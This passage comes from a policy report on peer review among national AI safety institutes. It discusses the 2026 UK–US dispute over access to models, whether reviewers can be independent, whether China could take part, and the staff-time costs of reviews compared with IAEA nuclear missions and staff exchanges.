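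Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had left Britain's institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and that it was working with the American government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

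On 24 September Politico explained why. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that Politico's sources were a senior American official and one other person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that American agencies should test first "because they're American companies".

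A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Neither company would comment. Kommersant, citing Politico, reported that the companies did not object to the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal to submit a model within a month, although Stan names only Mythos 5.1.

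On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the companies could again give Britain early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says that the restored access also covers Google DeepMind. Reuters could not obtain comment from the White House or the companies for *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), which relies on the Telegraph for its account of the change. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also treated access as restored when they wrote in November.

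The 17-day interruption that they and others cite runs from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 at least 15 days before Politico's report, so the gap for this model was at least a month. Butcher says the White House request prompted Anthropic's decision. This fits the dates only if the request was made before news of it broke, which is plausible because the American official called it established policy for every new frontier model.

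### Would close partners still agree to a review?

The dispute is strong evidence that friendship between governments does not secure early access to models. Britain has the most experienced institute in the Network and a close intelligence partnership with Washington, and its prime minister had met President Trump at the UN two days before Politico's report. It still lost access because of a request that, as far as anyone has reported, was not backed by any law. Even if lobbying restores access, another such request could end it.

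This evidence is much less informative about whether a government would accept a peer review. The White House wanted to test the models first. Nobody reported that it distrusted British methods, feared a leak from the institute or objected to foreigners seeing how American testers work. A review team spending a week in London on procedures and old transcripts would not have needed Mythos 5.1, so it could have kept working throughout the dispute.

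The decision came from a White House office, and the public accounts give the American testing centre no part in it, so an invitation signed only by the centre's director would be worth little. The terms of reference would also need approval from officials who could later overrule the centre. The IRRS rule that the government requests the mission is a good one here.

The other difficulty arises in London, where an institute that has just recovered its access will be nervous about letting a Kenyan or French reviewer read files about American models, even old ones. It may first want permission from the developers, and perhaps from the American government. Even if the British government consented fully to a review, it might not have the right to share some of the most useful files. Institutes should therefore add a clause on peer review to their access agreements now, so that they don't have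 to request permission again for each mission.

### Can ten members provide independent reviewers?

Most members have some connection with the British institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that other countries often set up their institutes with British help, and several use Inspect. These connections help in daily work, but a reviewer may hesitate to criticise the people who helped set up the reviewer's own institute. Nuclear peers were sometimes lenient with Japan even though they came from a much larger pool.

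Suppose the UK institute were under review and the organisers excluded every institute with an obvious tie to it. Canada's institute shares research funding with it, and Australia's and the EU's used its software for their part of the 2025 cybersecurity exercise. The most likely reciprocal review would pair it with the American centre. That leaves France, Japan, Kenya, Korea and Singapore. They could form a decent team, but the strict rule excludes the EU AI Office, the only member with legal powers, and the American centre, which has long experience of testing models before release. A milder rule would work better. Reviewers would declare their ties, the report would list those ties, and nobody would lead a review of an institute that had paid or trained them.

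A ban on reciprocal reviews also limits how many institutes can supply reviewers for each team, because only one institute in each pair can review the other. With n members there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if the work is shared equally, each institute can draw reviewers from at most (n − 1)/2 others. That means one other institute if three members take part, two if five do, and four if all ten do. Five willing members are therefore about the minimum for a scheme in which no institute is judged by only one other.

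Organisers can fill the other seats with outsiders. A metrologist would ask about uncertainty, an auditor about the role of ministers, and a security engineer about who reads the alerts at night. None of them needs the Network's goodwill for their next job. They would also guard against the research "monoculture" that Thurnherr warns could develop if institutes share so much that they stop checking one another's results. A review team made up entirely of Inspect users would be an example of such a monoculture.

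### Could China take part?

American and Russian reviewers worked together in Beijing on the 2025 IRRS mission, so political rivalry alone does not rule out Chinese participation. China belongs to the IAEA, took part in accepting its standards and has a single nuclear regulator that could invite the reviewers. In AI, however, China is outside the Network, and its safety association is a group of existing bodies. Organisers would first have to find out which of these bodies could represent the Chinese government and give reviewers access to its files.

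AI safety reviews are also more sensitive than nuclear ones, because a better way to draw out a model's hacking abilities might give a rival an advantage, while a better way to inspect a civilian reactor gives it little. Thurnherr's reasons for caution include the help that leaked methods could give geopolitical competitors. The American centre has a mandate to assess adversaries' AI systems, so it is very unlikely to invite Chinese officials to inspect its work. China could object just as strongly to American officials in a Chinese laboratory.

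Smaller steps look possible. A Chinese expert could observe a review in a country on workable terms with both China and the United States, such as Singapore, as a Japanese observer accompanied the nuclear review team in China. The reviewers could limit that visit to incident response, record-keeping and the supervision of agents during tests, where better practice in one country helps protect others. Chinese and foreign testers could also run the same evaluation on an open-weight model without access to anyone's secrets. The World Internet Conference has recommended joint evaluations, which suggests some Chinese interest.

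Britain might be able to bring China into the reviews. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps the UK in touch with both the United States and China, though its position is delicate. China is also a member of the G20. But the United States might leave a scheme that gave China a formal role, and the Network would then have gained one of the two leading AI powers and lost the other.

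### A few willing members, or everyone?

Starting small has good precedents. France hosted the first full-scope IRRS mission in 2006, long before such reviews became routine, and the measurement institutes' arrangement began with 38 states. Five willing institutes could agree on a dozen requirements much faster than ten could. They could also make their early mistakes in private. The first questionnaire will surely contain bad questions, and it is better to find them among colleagues who want the reviews to succeed than in front of a government looking for a reason to refuse.

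The objection is that a closed group would persuade nobody outside it. If Canadian and Australian testers praised the British institute, an official in Beijing or Delhi would take this mainly as a sign of good relations between the three. American developers and sceptical members of parliament in London might be equally unconvinced. The institutes that volunteer are also likely to be the ones with the least to hide, so the reviews would miss those that most need them.

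This objection is right about credibility, but a small group could still start with reviews meant to improve its own work. If a review finds that nobody monitors an alarm at night, the problem is worth fixing whether or not China believes the report. The founding group should present its first reviews this way and should not use them to certify anyone as trustworthy. It can make later claims more believable by publishing its requirements at the outset, reserving at least one seat on each team for an outsider, and announcing when other countries may apply. It should also review its strongest member early. If reviewers who depend on the British institute's software can publish an unwelcome finding about that institute, outsiders will have some reason to take the next report seriously.

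## Would reviews strengthen the institutes or drain them?

Short reviews would probably strengthen most institutes, but full IRRS missions would drain the smaller ones. The host does most of the work and can spend more than ten working days on a review for each day that a visitor spends on site. Nuclear regulators report that preparing for a review exposes weaknesses, but there is little evidence that reviews get them the staff they lack. No AI institute is known to have hosted such a review, so this evidence comes from other fields.

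### What nuclear regulators gained

The best-documented benefit of a review comes from the self-assessment that staff do before the reviewers arrive. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission hosted an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) team in October 2010 to examine its oversight of operating reactors. Leeds (2012), in *Scheduling a Follow-up Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission*, told the commissioners that the mission had required staff to carry out a rigorous self-assessment, which identified several possible improvements that the visiting team then developed further. Leeds was arguing for a follow-up mission and had reason to praise the first one, but Japan's regulator described a similar effect from its preparations in 2025.

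Gavrilas adds that a self-assessment can train new employees and teach experienced ones about other parts of the agency. AI institutes might gain more from this than nuclear regulators do, because the institutes are so young that much of what their testers know may not be written down.

Fixing a gap can take much longer than finding it. The 2010 team made only 2 recommendations to the American regulator, along with 20 suggestions, and identified 25 good practices. Both recommendations concerned the regulator's management system, and the regulator finished work on the second in June 2018, nearly eight years after the mission.

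Reviewers should also learn from their hosts. The IAEA lists the exchange of experience among experts as a benefit of the missions, and Gavrilas says that the American regulator supports missions abroad partly to gain ideas for its own programmes. But neither names a method that a reviewer took home and introduced. The IAEA's *Sharing Lessons Learned from Peer Review Services to Enhance Nuclear Safety* describes a 2018 workshop whose main conclusion was that good practices needed to spread more widely, which suggests that many hadn't spread far. A tester who spent a week reading another institute's transcripts would surely come back with ideas, but nobody seems to have measured how often nuclear reviewers do.

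There is better evidence that reviews help small countries, at least with their laws. Malta hosted its first mission in 2015. The IAEA (2020) reported that by the follow-up in March 2020, Malta had established a new regulatory body and adopted a law on nuclear safety and radiation protection, but still had trouble recruiting and training staff. Croatia had also taken steps on every finding from its 2015 mission, but the review team still called for more resources, according to *More Staff Needed For Regulatory Activities, Says IAEA* (Dalton, 2019). Both countries also have to follow EU rules on nuclear safety, so the reviews may not account for all the changes.

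France is a useful test of whether a published finding brings in money. It hosted a review mission in 2014, and the follow-up team in 2017 found that it had implemented 14 of 16 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. One of the remaining two concerned resources. ASNR's *IRRS follow-up mission to France* records that the government had increased staff at the regulator and its technical support body for 2015–2017, but by less than the regulator had requested. The 2014 review may have helped to win those posts, but it's impossible to tell what the government would have done without it.

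Reviewers also raised staffing concerns in other large countries. Power Technology's *IAEA finds UK nuclear regulation strong* reports that the 2024 follow-up team was concerned about a lack of expert recruits in Britain, which had already affected regulatory work. In China, the 2025 team said the regulator's staffing had to keep pace with the growing industry, according to Energy Market Price's *Chinese authorities need to keep pace* (2025). Reviewers raised the subject in six countries, including Japan, often more than once.

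A finance ministry may discount a finding that an institute is understaffed, since regulators rarely conclude that a fellow regulator has too many staff. An AI review team could make the finding harder to dismiss by linking the shortage to a specific failure. As a hypothetical example, the team might report that nobody was available to stop a test on 40 nights last year.

### The cost in days

The 2025 mission to China brought 20 outside experts for 12 days, or 240 expert-days on site, not counting the four IAEA staff members or anyone's preparation. Follow-up missions take less expert time. Britain's in 2024 took seven experts seven days, or 49 expert-days, to check 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*.

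The table compares a mission on the scale of the Chinese one with a hypothetical light review by five people. The percentages show the burden if one institute supplied every reviewer, assuming each employee works 220 days a year.

| | IRRS-sized mission | Light review (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers and time on site | 20 for 12 days | 5 for 5 days |
| Expert-days per review | 240 | 25 |
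| Expert-days a year, with ten institutes reviewed every three years | 800 | 83 |
| Share of the British institute's working time (100 technical staff) | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Share of the EU evaluation unit's working time (36 staff) | 10% | 1% |

The ten members could easily staff the light reviews. If they shared the work equally, each would supply about eight expert-days a year, or about 17 if reading, travel and writing doubled the time. Full missions every three years would take almost ten times as many expert-days. Even on the IRRS's ten-year cycle, they would take 240 a year in total, nearly three times as many as the light reviews.

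A review takes more of the host's staff time than the visitors'. Leeds expected the American follow-up mission to bring eight to ten visitors for one week, and estimated that it would occupy the equivalent of 1.7 full-time employees in one year and 1.44 in the next. That is about 690 working days for the host and 40 to 50 for the visitors, or 14 to 17 host days for each visitor day. The visit involved no travel to power stations, and only five experts came in the end.

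At the same ratio, a light review would take up 350 to 430 working days of the host's staff time. The British institute would lose up to 2% of its technical staff's working time that year, and the EU evaluation unit about 5%. An institute with ten employees would lose 16–20%, which is far too much for a week of advice.

The ratio probably overstates what a light review would need. The American regulator planned three teams for the follow-up, covering technical matters, liaison and communications, and it also had to explain its response to Fukushima. If two employees spent four weeks on a short self-assessment and their colleagues gave 20 days to interviews, the total would be 60 working days, or under 3% of a ten-person institute's year. The length of the questionnaire therefore matters much more to a small host than the number of visitors does.

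Gavrilas's staff asked foreign nuclear regulators that had recently hosted a repeat review mission, and nearly all said it had taken at least as much work as the first. Some could not reuse their old self-assessments because the questions, the IAEA standards or national rules had changed. The IAEA has cut the number of questions by 75%, but Gavrilas still calls the exercise resource-intensive. Methods for testing AI change faster than nuclear rules, so an AI safety institute could probably reuse even less of its self-assessment after three years.

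### A large regulator that postponed its review

The American nuclear regulator recently had to decide whether a review was worth the effort. In September 2024, Gavrilas recommended a review mission covering only radioactive materials, partly because the reactor staff had too much other work. Gavrilas warned that a mission that included reactors might divert enough people to damage the agency's reputation, and said it should wait until the early 2030s.

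The three commissioners accepted the narrower mission a year later, in written votes on the staff paper, *SECY-24-0076*. Wright (2025), the chairman, thought it was the wrong time to include reactors because licensing work was increasing. Crowell (2025) saw much to gain from a full mission but doubted that the agency had the money or staff for one. Marzano called the reviews resource-intensive but of "tremendous value", and also voted for the narrower scope. Safford (2025) recorded the final decision in *Staff Requirements* in November 2025 and told staff to wait three years before requesting the mission. If the visit comes about two years after the request, as the staff had planned, it will take place around 2030, two decades after the first.

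The postponement is good evidence that reviews are a real burden, because the commissioners supported peer review and still put it off. The burden was not their only reason, since a new law and executive orders also required them to overhaul the agency's procedures. But AI institutes are rarely free of such pressures, so an institute that waits for a quiet year may never host a review.

### Who would supply the reviewers?

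IRRS missions draw on about 120 international experts a year, according to *Workshop to learn the lessons from IRRS missions* (2023) from ONR, the British nuclear regulator. Light reviews of ten AI institutes every three years would need about 17 reviewers a year, but only a few of the Network's members have much experience of testing dangerous capabilities.

Suppose each review team needs two specialists in testing AI agents, and only three institutes can provide them. Including preparation, each of the three would give up about 22 working days a year, or a month of one person's time. Even a small institute could spare that if it could choose the month, but the specialists review teams most need are the same people an institute needs when a company hands over a new model.

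Testing is also getting slower while companies release models faster. AISI reports that evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive, with some now needing hundreds of millions of tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. It also found that tests with a fixed computing budget can underestimate what newer models can do. An institute that loses its best agent tester for a week may have to run a shorter test and get a misleadingly low score.

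The organisers can reduce this risk by naming a reserve reviewer for each specialist seat and letting an institute recall its employee if an important model arrives. The host should also be able to postpone a visit, but only once and for no more than three months. Without a limit, any host could keep citing new models to postpone its review indefinitely.

Who pays would matter most to the poorer members. The host of an IRRS mission covers the team's travel costs, so a small institute hosting a review on the same terms would pay for this as well as its own staff's time. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests joint funding for members that lack the resources to take part in the Network's working groups. The same fund could pay for travel to reviews, probably at very little cost to the richer members.

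### Would small institutes gain, or just fill in forms?

After the IAEA reviewed its own internal regulator, Lydie Evrard, who heads the agency's safety department, said every regulatory body could benefit enormously from a review, whatever its size. Some smaller regulators disagree. Many American states regulate certain radioactive materials themselves, and a full or materials-only IRRS mission would involve them, so they would have had to supply answers for a review that the federal regulator wanted. The board that represents them told Gavrilas's staff that taking part would place an undue burden on the states, and recommended against it.

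A small AI institute could be in the same position if larger members designed the questionnaire around their own work. Nearly half of its answers might be "not applicable", but its staff would still have to write them. Expectations that rise in stages, as in the IRRS module for newcomers to nuclear power, would avoid much of this.

Training would help too. OAP, Thailand's nuclear regulator, began preparing for a 2025 mission by holding a meeting on how the review works and a workshop on the self-assessment. The Network could offer something similar online in an afternoon.

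Another kind of review is designed to help the host. IMPEL, a network of European environmental authorities, sends five experts, a team leader and a rapporteur (who writes the report) to an authority that wants advice. The host chooses the subject, such as permits or inspections, and IMPEL stresses that the review is not an audit. Because the host has so much control, this model would do little for public trust, but an institute that wants help has good reason to show reviewers its weakest work.

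Kenya could use a review visit to decide whether to buy or borrow computing capacity and which tests its staff should learn first. Canada, which has no documented run of a model in the joint exercises, could ask for help with one. The visitors could stay two extra days to run a small test with the host's staff, giving them practice as well as a report.

Small members should also send reviewers abroad before they host a review themselves. A Kenyan tester on a team in London would see complete logs, discarded runs and arguments about prompts, most of which never reach a published report. Inexperienced reviewers would contribute less to the findings, so a team of five should probably include no more than one.

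### Staff exchanges and other cheaper routes

Britain and Canada are trying some of the alternatives. On 13 October 2026 they renewed their partnership on AI security while Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was visiting London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

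- AI security standards that are compatible enough for each country to recognise the other's practices;
- more sharing of information, including sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand;
- regular technical exchanges on new capabilities, risks and evaluation methods.

Under the third heading, the two governments are also "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". The announcement gives no number of people, budget or date. The original partnership of May 2024 had already provided for secondments, but more than two years later the governments were still exploring the idea. Staff exchanges are evidently hard to arrange, perhaps because neither institute wants to lose a good tester for months.

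A three-month exchange takes about 65 working days, two and a half times as long as the visitors spend on a light review. But the visitor does useful work for the host and gains skills that are hard to learn in a week of interviews. Japan's nuclear regulator used both to improve its inspectors' training. The review identified the weakness, and the exchange with the American regulator helped to fix it.

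A staff exchange is a poor substitute for a review when something is wrong. In the invented example of a five-day review, nobody was reading the alerts that arrived at night. A visiting tester might have noticed this within a month, but would have had no duty to report it and, as a guest and temporary colleague, some reason to keep quiet. No follow-up team would have come back to check.

Coordinated evaluations add less work than they seem to, because both institutes may have wanted to test the model anyway. They can also expose faults, as the 2024 pilot did in Singapore's software. Institutes without access to unreleased models can practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A tester in Nairobi can therefore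 learn on a model that is nearly up to date. However, coordinated tests would not show whether a minister has changed a report.

Shared software is the easiest option for the institutes that use it, but someone has to maintain it. *Lessons from Developing and Maintaining Open-Source AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that checking the quality of new evaluations takes a lot of work and often a subject expert, and that many are poorly documented. Much of this work therefore falls to the institute that maintains the software, usually the British one. AISI also released an Engineering Playbook around the time of the Network's July 2026 meeting. Small institutes can use such tools immediately, but they still need someone who can tell when a result looks wrong.

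*Safer together*, which presents a report by the think tank The Future Society, suggests that institutes specialise, with one perhaps focusing on incident response and another on technical tests, so that they compete less for scarce experts. It also warns that political tensions could end such cooperation and leave an institute without a skill it needs. Britain's temporary loss of access to American models in 2026 makes that warning more convincing, although the dispute was about models rather than expertise.

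According to UK AISI, France's INESIA recommends asking which decision a test will inform, starting with a light test, and going deeper only if the result justifies it. This saves time but conflicts somewhat with AISI's finding that low-budget tests can underestimate new models. Testers have good reason to continue after a worrying result, but a reassuring one may just mean that they stopped too early. It is therefore essential to follow INESIA's advice to state a test's limitations.

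Institutes could use the same advice to decide whether to host a review. The EU's evaluation unit, for example, could invite a team while it is still deciding how to monitor agent tests, so that the findings could change its plans. If it only needs to learn a new testing method, it should ask the UK institute to lend it a staff member for three months.
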